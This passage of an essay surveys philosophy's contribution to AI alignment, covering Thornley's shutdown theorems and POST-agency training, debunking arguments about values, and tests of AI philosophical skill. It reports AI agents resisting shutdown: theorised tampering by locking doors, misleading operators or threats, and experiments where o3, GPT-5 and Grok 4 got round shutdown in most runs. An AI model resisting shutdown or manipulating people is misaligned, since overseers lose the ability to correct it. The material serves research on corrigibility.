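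Thornley's first theorem is that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it prefers the opposite. Suppose an agent wants to discover facts and expects to discover more of them if it stays on. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button, and that locking the door would cut the chance to 10 per cent. Since it does not mind locking doors, the fourth condition implies that it will lock the door.

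An agent with no preference about the button would avoid this problem. The second theorem shows that such a lack of preference is rare if the agent's preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Suppose the agent could live any of six short lives, in which it discovers zero to five facts before an early shutdown, or any of six long lives with the same totals. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If it ranks a short life with three facts equal to a long life with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to that long life, because any improvement breaks a tie. For the same reason, no short life can tie with two different long ones, so at most six of the 36 pairings of a short life with a long one are ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent has a preference and therefore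 a motive to interfere.

Interfering usually takes time and effort, but Thornley's third theorem is that a patient agent will sometimes do it anyway. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today and nothing tomorrow. Suppose also that it is indifferent between discovering nothing tomorrow and shutting down tonight. By transitivity, it prefers nothing today and 101 facts tomorrow to 50 facts today followed by shutdown, so it would give up today's discoveries to stay on. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

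Thornley proved that agents that meet certain conditions will often interfere with their off button. A useful agent with a working off button may still be possible, but a designer who wants to be sure of avoiding interference has to build an agent that breaks at least one of those conditions.

The obvious way to break the sixth is to train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts this would work reliably. Developers can penalise an agent for blocking the button, but it could also tamper by misleading its operators, making threats, building a decoy button or getting another agent to block the real one. Nobody could be confident that the agent had learned a general aversion to tampering rather than a list of forbidden tricks, or that the aversion would survive an unusually tempting opportunity.

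Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks this gives up too early. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Thornley's first theorem concerns what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop, and Thorstad thinks the request can change those preferences for two reasons. It is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying and disobeying them. Getting from the theorem to a catastrophe requires assuming that the agent hardly cares about people at all, and Thorstad says this assumption needs its own defence.

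This is a good reply for an agent whose goals are roughly right, but a weak one for an agent that wants only paperclips, the stock example of a misaligned machine, because a request to stop is no evidence that stopping would produce more paperclips. The disagreement is therefore about how likely training is to produce such an agent, and experiments so far do not settle it. Thorstad discusses one in which thirteen models worked through maths problems after a warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of them, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to allow it, the figure fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. This suggests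 that the behaviour came more from unclear instructions than from a drive to survive, though the test involved no serious stakes.

Thornley wanted a safeguard that would work even on the paperclip agent, and he found it by dropping completeness. Many people have no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. If they valued pistachio and mint exactly equally, they would also prefer mint with chips to pistachio. Philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang wrote about such cases long before anyone thought of using them in a machine. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are. POST stands for "preferences only between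 same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent.

In this proposal, an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random. This raises the worry that it would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run, so it chooses between gambles that each leave some chance of every length of time. He also assumes, as he expects of competent agents, that the agent will not accept a loss to shift the odds between options it has no preference between. For example, a customer who doesn't mind which flavour a prize wheel lands on will not bribe the ice cream seller to rig it. From these conditions he proves that the agent will never accept a loss to change how long it is likely to run.

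His example is an agent that wants paperclips and knows that its operators are trying to switch it off. By resisting, it would lose one paperclip now but would probably stay on longer.

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Average expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

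An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. An agent trained on Thornley's plan compares only options of the same length, finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in either case, and lets the operators go ahead, even though it doesn't care about people at all. The guarantee covers only cases in which resisting means giving something up, but Thornley expects most cases to be like this.

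Decision theorists have long warned that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to a money pump, a series of trades in which it ends up paying for something it could have had for nothing. A clever agent might notice this risk and complete its preferences to avoid it. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan at the outset and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but Thornley's argument requires only that an agent could do it.

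Thorstad objects that the plan would make agents pass up large gains. He compares the agent to a man who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he will be better off having kept his money, so he should not pay. The man overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad describes an agent that collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An agent trained to be neutral presses the button only half the time, even if the extra steps would let it collect far more coins. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he would much rather stay out of jail, but the neutral agent has no such preference about how long it runs, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. That is correct, but a user who wanted the coins still ends up with fewer of them.

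The plan has at least been tested in experiments. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins in small grids. The agents learned both to choose randomly between lengths and to collect efficiently within each length. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen and colleagues extended the work to neural networks and language models. They cut an agent's reward each time it repeated a length it had already chosen in a run of 32 rounds. On unfamiliar grids, these agents collected a larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did, by 11 per cent with one training algorithm and 18 per cent with another. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suspect that the randomness kept the agents from memorising the training grids.

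Cullen and colleagues then gave two small language models 500 written scenarios, unlike those in training, in which the model could pay to delay its shutdown. Training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For both models, the share of scenarios in which paying was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1 per cent or less. This is encouraging, but a probability of 0.30 is far from the "never" in Thornley's proof, and the models were picking from labelled options, not running a business or a laboratory. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when doing so was better in every respect, so it may have learned a cruder rule than the researchers intended.

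Thornley calls the shutdown problem an engineering problem more than a philosophical one. Unlike the choice between Gabriel's targets, it can be settled with data, because a test could show that an agent resists shutdown. Philosophers contributed a method and a distinction to the work on this problem.

### Arguments against a system's values

A third problem concerns the origin of human values. Dale and Saad borrow an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, the moral beliefs that natural selection shaped are unjustified for the same reason, because selection favoured whatever helped people's ancestors to reproduce.

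The most ambitious version of the debunking argument that Dale and Saad consider concludes that human values are deeply and irremediably mistaken. The pill example does not support so strong a conclusion, since learning about the pill removes the justification for a belief without showing that it is false. One could add, as the philosopher Sharon Street does, that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had happened to produce the right values. But that assumes moral truth is independent of what people care about, and Street concluded that it is not. If morality depends on people's attitudes, as etiquette does, a different evolutionary history would have produced different moral truths rather than a species that was wrong about everything. Dale and Saad doubt that this makes alignment safe from debunking, partly because evolution may also have influenced the belief that morality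 depends on attitudes.

Narrower debunking arguments are easier to accept, and they bear on whose interests an aligned system should count. Evolution may explain why people favour their own group without showing that they are right to. If evolution also explains why they rank human beings above animals, or above any digital minds that may one day exist, then a procedure based only on human preferences has a built-in bias.

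The most unusual part of Dale and Saad's case is that an AI system may change its values because it finds one of these arguments convincing, even if the argument is bad. They consider what developers could do. Hiding the arguments is unlikely to work, because the premises are scattered throughout the text that models learn from, and a system that noticed the gap might infer that its makers had something to hide. Training the system to accept every debunking argument would soon remove the values its developers wanted. Training it to accept only the good ones requires a reliable way to tell which are good, which philosophers do not have. Even then, the system might generalize wrongly, so that after learning to give up a bias towards humans, it also gave up the idea that friends and family matter. If it first encountered such arguments after its release, its values would change after testing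 had ended.

This is a prediction about how capable systems will reason, and human experience gives some reason to doubt it. People who accept a debunking argument in a seminar generally seem to still keep their promises. A machine might respond the same way, or it might take its conclusions more seriously than people do.

Dale and Saad want systems that hold their values steady by default but let people change those values, because a powerful system that wrongly accepts a bad argument could do irreversible harm. If a system wrongly ignores a good argument, people are left with the values they already had and can correct the system later. This proposal faces the difficulty Thornley studied, since an agent may resist correction for the same reasons that it resists shutdown.

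Dale and Saad also propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In their example, three copies of the language model GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral rules and a defender of common sense. The three read fabricated evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad, then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. One vote against is enough to prevent the killing. Dale and Saad admit that the scheme suits only situations in which doing nothing is safe, which rules out driving on a motorway. Three copies of one model may also all accept the same bad argument, even when they play different parts.

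### The rest of the field

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on alignment, suggested in *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019) that philosophers might be staying away from alignment because they did not know how many philosophical problems it contained. Some of the problems he lists are close to Gabriel's, such as how an AI should combine the preferences of several users. One of the less familiar problems is whether AI will speed up other kinds of intellectual progress more than philosophy, which would leave people with great power and no better idea of what to do with it. Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to expect more problems like these, which is that people keep having to apply old concepts to unfamiliar cases because of AI.

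Readers who replied to Dai disagreed about what belonged on the list. One proposed an almost entirely different set of problems, starting with what it takes for a system to have goals at all. Intent alignment depends on the answer, because it requires a system to try to do what its user wants. Dai thought the economists' definition of a rational agent, as something that maximises a utility function, already worked well. Another reader argued that some of Dai's questions were closed, because no argument for an ethical theory could be rigorous enough to establish it. If so, the search for the true moral theory, which Gabriel set aside for his own reasons, cannot succeed, but the shutdown problem is unaffected. The philosophers William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini chose topics for their 2025 survey of AI safety by where philosophers have contributed or are well placed to.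 These include ethics, the interpretation of what goes on inside a model, and the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors.

Philosophers have begun to organise around these questions. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, ran a fellowship for philosophers. That year, as Dale and Saad record, David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett and other prominent philosophers signed the center's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* and a research group at the London School of Economics both launched in October 2026. AI companies employ philosophers too. Gabriel wrote his paper at DeepMind, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training, works on Claude's character at Anthropic.

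Hiring shows demand for philosophers, but it doesn't prove that alignment needs them, since a company may be mistaken about what it needs or may like the reassurance that an ethicist on staff gives customers and regulators. A design that philosophical work changed is better evidence, such as the training method that Cullen and colleagues tested. Nobody would think of rewarding an agent for choosing at random between a short life and a much better long one without first seeing that having no preference between two things is different from ranking them equal.

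## Whether alignment can be left to engineers, or to AI itself

An engineer can agree that philosophers improved one training method and still think that alignment, on the whole, can do without them. The case runs like this:

1. A system does not need the right values. It needs only intent alignment, as Paul Christiano defined it in 2018: it tries to do what its user wants.
2. What a user wants is a fact about that user, and a capable system can find it out.
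3. As long as people can correct the system, they can put right whatever it gets wrong.
4. Questions about morality and the mind can therefore wait until people have more time, and better AI to help them.
5. So nobody has to answer a philosophical question in order to align AI.

Philosophers have disagreed about ethics for more than two thousand years, and a plan that depends on their agreement will never start. The engineer's plan also avoids the domination that Gabriel feared, because users bring their own aims and nobody builds one moral doctrine into everyone's machine. People already have similar arrangements with solicitors, who can serve clients well without a theory of the good life, while the courts deal with clients who want something wicked.

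### One request to an assistant

Suppose a woman tells her assistant, "Help me write to my brother so that we're speaking again." They fell out over their father's will, and she owes him four thousand pounds that neither has mentioned for years. The assistant could ask her whether the letter should mention the debt, but her answer would depend on how it worded the question. She will say yes if it asks, "Shall we leave the money out, so as not to open old wounds?", but no if it asks, "Do you want to avoid admitting that you still owe him?"

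More data about the woman would not help, because she had no settled wish about the debt until the assistant asked. The assistant's developers need a rule for such cases. The assistant could go by her first answer, the answer she gives after hearing both questions, or the one she would still stand by in a year. Choosing between these rules means deciding which of a person's wishes have authority over the others, which is an old philosophical question about autonomy. The second premise is therefore false as it stands.

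The engineer can reply that a tactful friend would write two letters and let her choose, without any theory of autonomy, and that a mistake would do the family little harm. This is a good reply for most requests, but it gets weaker as the assistant gets better at predicting her. If the assistant knows that she will pick whichever letter she reads first, it makes the choice for her by deciding the order. "Try to do what she wants" then gives it no guidance, because what she wants will depend on what it does.

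### Choices that cannot wait

The third premise depends on people noticing when something has gone wrong and on the system letting them correct it. Thornley's theorems give reason to think that a useful agent won't let people correct it unless somebody designs it to.

Developers can't put off every question, because training settles some of them whether or not anyone has thought about them. For example, developers have to reward or penalise what an assistant does when its user wants to overcharge a flatmate. If the people rating its answers ignore the flatmate's interests, the model learns to ignore them too. Training also determines whose instructions the model follows when the user and the company disagree, and whether a clever user can argue it out of its values. These answers are mostly provisional, though, because companies can retrain or replace a model, and correcting bad choices in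 a later version is ordinary engineering.

Postponing a philosophical question is harder to defend when mistakes made in the meantime can't be undone. A researcher who hoped to automate alignment research thought that questions about the moral status of AI could wait for a while because of longtermism, the view that how the far future goes matters most. On that view, a few decades of wronging machines would matter little by comparison. This argument for postponing one philosophical question assumes an answer to another, and Wei Dai objected that longtermism might be false. In that case the wrongs of those decades matter a great deal, and a later discovery that machines can suffer would not undo them.

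Dai also doubted that people could wait. AI systems will soon make persuasive arguments for their own rights, and "let's ignore this for now because of longtermism" is unlikely to satisfy the public. Powerful systems may have to make bargains and commitments before anyone has worked out how they should bargain, and some of those commitments could be permanent.

### Carlsmith on extending concepts

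Joe Carlsmith accepts most of the plan to postpone and delegate, but thinks it still needs one kind of philosophy. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) starts with how philosophers often take a concept that works well in familiar cases and ask how it applies to strange ones. For example, someone might define knowledge as justified true belief. But if you glance at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, your belief is true and you have good reason for it, yet most people would say you don't know the time. The philosopher then revises the definition, or sometimes overrules the intuition, until the two fit together, a result called reflective equilibrium.

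Engineers call a similar problem out-of-distribution generalisation, meaning how a system behaves in situations unlike its training data. Carlsmith finds the problem in several parts of alignment. A system that researchers have tested only where it could do no harm must behave well the first time it could do harm. People will have to apply their concepts to a world that AI has changed, and will want AI's help to do it. A system guided by a concept such as honesty will face decisions that no honest person has faced.

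Carlsmith calls the philosophy he has in mind "human-like" because there may be no correct way to do some of it. For example, people could extend their existing moral practices in more than one way to decide whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and perhaps no fact makes one of those ways right. They may still care very much that an AI does it their way, even if they can't say what their way is. Teaching an AI this would be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it mathematics. Different people might also extend the same concept differently, and Carlsmith's argument leaves open the question of "whose philosophy?", as it does the question of "aligned to whom?"

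An AI must then have both the capability to do philosophy that people would endorse on reflection and the disposition to do it that way when it matters. Carlsmith expects the capability to come eventually without special effort, since a superintelligence would know better than anyone how people would extend their concepts. His main concern is disposition. An AI may understand how to do such philosophy and still not be disposed to do it, just as a con man may understand what honesty requires and still deceive people.

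Carlsmith also thinks many people exaggerate philosophy's role in alignment. He rejects several of these exaggerations, including the claim that an AI's values must be exactly right. That might be true if people planned to let an AI rewrite itself without limit and then put it in charge of the universe, because a small initial error could become very large. He thinks people should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions, don't go rogue, and strengthen the institutions through which people deal with later problems.

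Another version requires concepts precise enough to withstand any amount of pressure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that nobody could build even a paperclip maximiser on purpose, because it would end up making odd objects that it counted as paperclips but people did not. Carlsmith answers that a concept only has to withstand the pressure that a particular system will put on it. A system that tries to be honest puts far less pressure on the concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible.

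He also thinks people can build advanced AI without first settling consciousness, ethics and decision theory, or even knowing how to settle them. People have never known the whole path ahead, and he thinks taking the next few steps well is enough. Nobody needs a sophisticated moral theory to see that an AI should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. Many hard cases, such as whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, matter less because they are odd, and an AI that is unsure can often ask.

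All of this supports leaving alignment to engineers, but Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AIs came to manipulate people systematically, yet nobody has a good account of where manipulation begins. Brainwashing clearly counts, but it is less clear whether an emotional speech does. A highly capable AI will be able to predict and steer people's reactions far better than parents can with their children, so it will constantly face the question of whether it is manipulating someone. It can't always settle this by asking people, because the situation may be too complicated to explain, there may be no time, or the AI's wording of the question may decide the answer, as with the letter to the brother.

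Carlsmith proposes that researchers first build AIs that don't go rogue and use them for less delicate tasks, then get their help with the harder philosophy. Policy on settling other planets can perhaps wait until then, but the question of manipulation can't, because the AIs that help with the research will already be in a position to manipulate the researchers. Researchers therefore need to get at least this part of the philosophy right before delegating the rest to AI.

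A reader of the essay objected that a world that actually faces this problem is already "absurdly dangerous". That is a reason to build such systems later, or never, but if anyone does build them, the systems will still need to avoid manipulating people, and somebody will have to work out what counts as manipulation.

### Work that is hard to check

Work is easiest to delegate when it is easier to check than to do. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check, and a computer can check a proof that no person has read. Dai worries that philosophy may be harder to check than to do. The researcher who wanted to automate alignment had conceded much of this. He could easily picture an AI writing a manifesto that was persuasive and very difficult to refute, but not a false mathematical claim with the same qualities.

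Dai raised three possible outcomes of training AI to do philosophy. The training might work. It might plainly fail, but by the time people found out, AI might already match them at everything except philosophy. Or it might appear to work while people accepted persuasive but wrong arguments. In that case, being able to correct the system would not help, because nobody would see a need to.

Carlsmith sees the difficulty too. Long-range forecasts are also hard to check, but forecasters can practise on questions that events will soon settle. Philosophers never get such results, and reaching agreement doesn't prove them right. Carlsmith suggests training AIs on examples of good philosophical reasoning in real situations, using the best human judges, and having AIs help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone. Researchers could also study what AIs conclude when given time to reflect, and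 look inside the models to see how they reasoned.

In a comment on the essay, Dai replies that human judgments may not be reliable when judging a system that is extremely good at winning approval, and that methods for supervising superhuman AI have been underwhelming so far. Dai adds that philosophers disagree so much that much of human philosophy must be wrong, so an AI that learned to do philosophy as people do would learn their errors too. Another commenter notes that some philosophers, including Peter Singer, reject reflective equilibrium as a method, and argues that developers should be wary of building it into AI as if it were beyond dispute.

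A sceptic once disagreed with Dai, arguing that models should acquire philosophical skill along with their other skills, because they learn from the existing philosophical literature and people grade their answers. If they didn't, the sceptic said, people would notice and would not trust them with important decisions, just as nobody would employ AI mathematicians who were bad at mathematics. The sceptic granted that training might reward philosophy that only looks good. But it might equally reward economic policies that only look good, so researchers should work on the general problem and treat philosophy as one case of it.

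Dai replied that people can probably recover from bad economic policies. But as Carlsmith points out, they recover from most philosophical mistakes too, so Dai's contrast applies only to the few that would be permanent. The comparison with mathematicians also has a weakness. People would notice an AI that was bad at mathematics because they can reliably check its proofs, but the dispute is about whether they have a similar way to check its philosophy.

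### Tests of AI philosophy

The sceptic made two predictions that researchers can test: that philosophical skill transfers from ordinary training, and that people can tell when it hasn't.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 critiques of short argumentative texts and rated them by hand. They reasoned that people who can't say whether a moral theory is true can often still say whether an objection to it succeeds. They then had language models rate the same critiques. When a model put two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, it received a penalty equal to the gap between their human ratings. The average penalty was 0.173 for random guessing, 0.158 for a version of GPT-3.5, and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model they tried.

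Newer models generally did better, as the sceptic would expect. But when Cooper and colleagues compared models with and without the ability to think at length before answering, this ability made little difference and sometimes lowered scores. Their best guess is that companies train it mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it does not carry over to philosophy. If so, the training behind much of the recent progress in AI has done little to improve models at philosophy. The models in the study are now old, but METR's 2026 tests of philosophical judgment suggest the same. The scores may also overstate the models' ability. Most of the model-written critiques were weak, so a model could score fairly well by recognising their style.

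One of the texts contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The objection in one critique, that the first premise already contains an "ought", is mistaken. That premise only reports what she believes, and you can report that the Romans believed in Jupiter without believing in him yourself. The moral claim is in the second premise, because if all her beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Three human raters gave the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and praised its insight.

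People caught that error, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of Dai. But the argument was only three lines long, and the raters were experts who typically spent five to fifteen minutes on each short example. Errors would be harder to catch in a long argument from a system smarter than its readers.

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is relevant to the second prediction. The study followed 16 philosophy scholars and students from 2023 to 2025, interviewing them every year and having them assess philosophical answers without knowing who or what had written them. According to Weinberg's *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026), on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the participants at first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally criticized it on principle for lacking understanding, a body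 and responsibility. In the blind assessments, however, they credited AI with the kind of originality people usually associate with human philosophers.

Weinberg suspects some moving of the goalposts, while the researchers suggest that AI led the participants to think harder about what philosophy is. With only 16 participants, the study provides little evidence about the profession as a whole. The ratings also don't show that the AI reasoned well, since an original argument can be unsound. But they suggest that philosophers' stated opinions of AI are a poor guide to how they will react to its work when they don't know its source.

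A larger test is under way in the first *AI Philosophy Competition*, which Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore announced in September 2026. Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic, written mostly by AI, and had to explain how they produced each one. The judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. Prizes total $6,000 for the best three essays and $5,000 for creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October, and the organisers will announce the results at the end of January. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) reports that an AI agent calling itself Clips wrote to him because it had an essay of about 2,300 words ready but was having trouble with the rule that every entry needs a human custodian.

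*AI Philosophy Competition* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, noted that the judges lean towards fairly technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. A strong result would therefore be weaker evidence of their ability in ethics, where Carlsmith's concerns are greatest. It would also do little to address Dai's worry, since essays win by persuading the judges. A more direct test would be to hide a subtle flaw in some of the essays and count how many judges find it.

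Philosophers are already delegating some of their work to AI. Max Noichl of Utrecht University estimates, in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), that 12 per cent of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, though the figure depends on the detection software and on how many false alarms one allows. The journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude had mostly written. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, so an expert was checking the work throughout.

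Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) that the quality of a philosophical view is hard to judge from the text alone, so readers reasonably treat expert human authorship as evidence of quality. He concludes that the same words from a language model would deserve less attention. If he is right, readers of philosophy have always judged work partly by who wrote it, and they lose that check when the author is an AI.

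The most promising way around the problem is to give AI the parts of philosophy that a machine can check. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) knows of no well-documented case of AI solving a philosophical problem, but he expects AI to help because a question in one area often depends on answers in several others. AI agents could translate large numbers of published theories into formal logic and search them for counterexamples. He thinks the best candidates are fields such as decision theory and formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief.

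Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are already building a system of this sort, called Pensatura. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes the goal as "philosophy on demand" for people with important decisions to make. For now, Pensatura takes only philosophical questions about AI research. It records each argument with its premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and other parts of the system can attack that claim. The prototype uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to test the arguments it has formalized. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that the premises are true or that they mean what a reader takes them to mean. Lean could pass the argument about Aunt Dahlia, because Bertie's duty to marry Madeline does follow from the premises. To find the fault, somebody has to ask what it would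 mean for all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs to be true.

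## Objections that alignment is politics, a distraction or a confused idea

Some critics think that neither philosophers nor engineers are the right people to decide what AI systems should aim at. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published an editorial in *Science* called "AI Safety on Whose Terms?". Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes it as an argument against a narrow technical approach. Lazar and Nelson wanted researchers to study an AI system together with the society around it, including the company that sells it and the people its decisions affect. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, they argued that technical work alone cannot determine how companies should be held accountable for what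 they build, or how people should govern a technology that may transform society.

### Who decides

It is a short step from this complaint to an objection to philosophical work on alignment:

1. Whoever sets an AI system's aims has power over the people it affects.
2. Being right about morality does not entitle anyone to power over other people.
3. So the main question is who is entitled to set the aims, not which aims are correct.
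4. Philosophers who argue about the correct values are therefore working on the wrong question.

Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, gives good reasons to accept the first premise. He says one person has power over another if they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do, for example by removing some of their options. A chatbot that refuses to draw a celebrity's face removes an option from everyone who uses it. Companies describe such refusals as aligning the model with human values. Lazar agrees that this is partly true, but points out that the company is also governing its users. Small effects can also add up. A system that shifted each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent would have very little power over any one of them, but could decide a close election.

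The second premise is familiar from the courts. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) uses Lazar's division of questions about power into who holds it, how they use it and what they use it for. It asks why Magistrate Smith may decide whether to grant someone bail while Joe may not. The reason can't be that Smith has better judgment, because Joe would have no right to jail anyone even if he were wiser than Smith. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) makes the same point about democracy, where a decision is legitimate because of the procedure that produced it, "whether correct or incorrect".

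*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers social media as evidence that a technology can be useful without being legitimate. People found the platforms useful, but there was still a political backlash against the private companies that had acquired so much power over public life. The example is imperfect because the platforms also did harm, or at least many people believed so, and they might have faced the same backlash even if a parliament had designed them.

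The argument goes wrong between the third step and the fourth, because who is entitled to set the aims is an old question of political philosophy. Suppose a government holds a vote on whether AI assistants may help their users overcharge a flatmate. Somebody has to decide whether the voters are the assistants' users, the citizens of one country, or everybody affected, including children and foreigners. They must also decide who writes the options and whether a majority may vote away the protection of a minority. An earlier vote on these matters would not help, since it would raise the same questions.

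Voters also need reasons for their choices. If a democratic decision can be legitimate but incorrect, a conscientious voter will want to know which option is correct, and telling her that the choice is hers won't help her decide.

This reply shows that the political question has philosophical content, but it doesn't show that philosophers should answer it for everyone. Proving that a voting rule is unfair doesn't give a philosopher the right to impose a fairer one. The objection therefore succeeds against a company that hires ethicists to find the right values and builds whatever they recommend into its AI. Gabriel tried to avoid this by looking for principles that people with different values could accept as fair.

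Lazar's later work doesn't draw the conclusion in step four. In a 2024 workshop report from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, he says the best hope of setting goals such as "safety" is to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power. In *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he says the most important question is on what basis AI companies think they have democratic authority to pursue such a disruptive technology. But in *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, a more recent set of slides, he also says that the question of what to align AI to "still needs more work (it always will)". He proposes that a system is aligned if it responds appropriately to the reasons that apply to it, and he thinks working out those reasons could occupy a whole new field of ethics.

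The slides also describe a conflict between safety and legitimacy. An obvious way to reduce the danger of powerful AI is to put a few people in charge of it, which might prevent the worst outcomes but sacrifice liberal democracy. Lazar looks for ways to advance without concentrating power so much, including AI agents that advocate for their users' rights. Whether or not this works, somebody has to judge how much danger is worth accepting for the sake of self-government, which is as much a philosophical question as a political one.

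The political objection also does not remove the technical problem. Even an assembly with perfect authority and excellent judgment would need an AI system that did what the assembly decided and let people switch it off.

### Present harms and future ones

Another objection is that discussing superintelligence takes effort away from the damage AI is already doing. Müller reports that opponents of the "big ethics" of human extinction want an ethics for the "small" problems of actual AI, which are small only in comparison with extinction. Amazon, for example, built a recruitment system that discriminated against women, presumably because the company's own past hiring had done so, and abandoned it in 2017. Other systems help to decide who gets credit or bail, often in ways that neither the applicant nor the experts can explain. Müller himself defends some discussion of catastrophe. *Big bang,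 low bar* reports that the editors of *Nature*, by contrast, urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

People who make this objection often combine a claim about motives with a claim about effects, and the evidence for each is different.

The best-known claim about motives comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 paper, they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks, became a dominant goal of the field through seven overlapping movements, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, introduces the paper's thesis that the ideals behind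 the goal are rooted in the eugenics movement. Gebru and Torres add that people pursuing AGI use the language of safety to escape responsibility for the harm they do.

Even if they are right about all of this, their argument resembles the evolutionary debunking arguments that Dale and Saad discussed, and it has the same limits. If you believe in the danger only because the head of an AI company told you so, learning that he profits from your belief should make you less confident. It doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, and it has no bearing on arguments you can check for yourself. Thornley's theorems about off buttons follow from their conditions, whatever anyone hoped to gain by proving them. The history matters more when a writer relies on an ideal, for instance that the best future is full of enhanced people, because knowing where an ideal came from can be a good reason to reexamine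 it.

Companies can also gain from either public concern about advanced AI or public dismissal of it. A company facing lawsuits over its present products may like the public to worry about future ones, while a company that wants no limits on its next model may prefer the public to think that superintelligence is science fiction. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything. The question is fair, because the label covers both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to prevent it.

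Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on motives. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, they think that nobody can safely build a system whose applications are undefined, and that researchers should build well-defined systems for particular purposes instead. Engineers test a bridge against a specification, and a machine meant to do everything doesn't obviously have one. This is a serious reason not to build AGI. But anyone who gives it is discussing whether very general AI can be safe, and the objection was that this discussion is a distraction.

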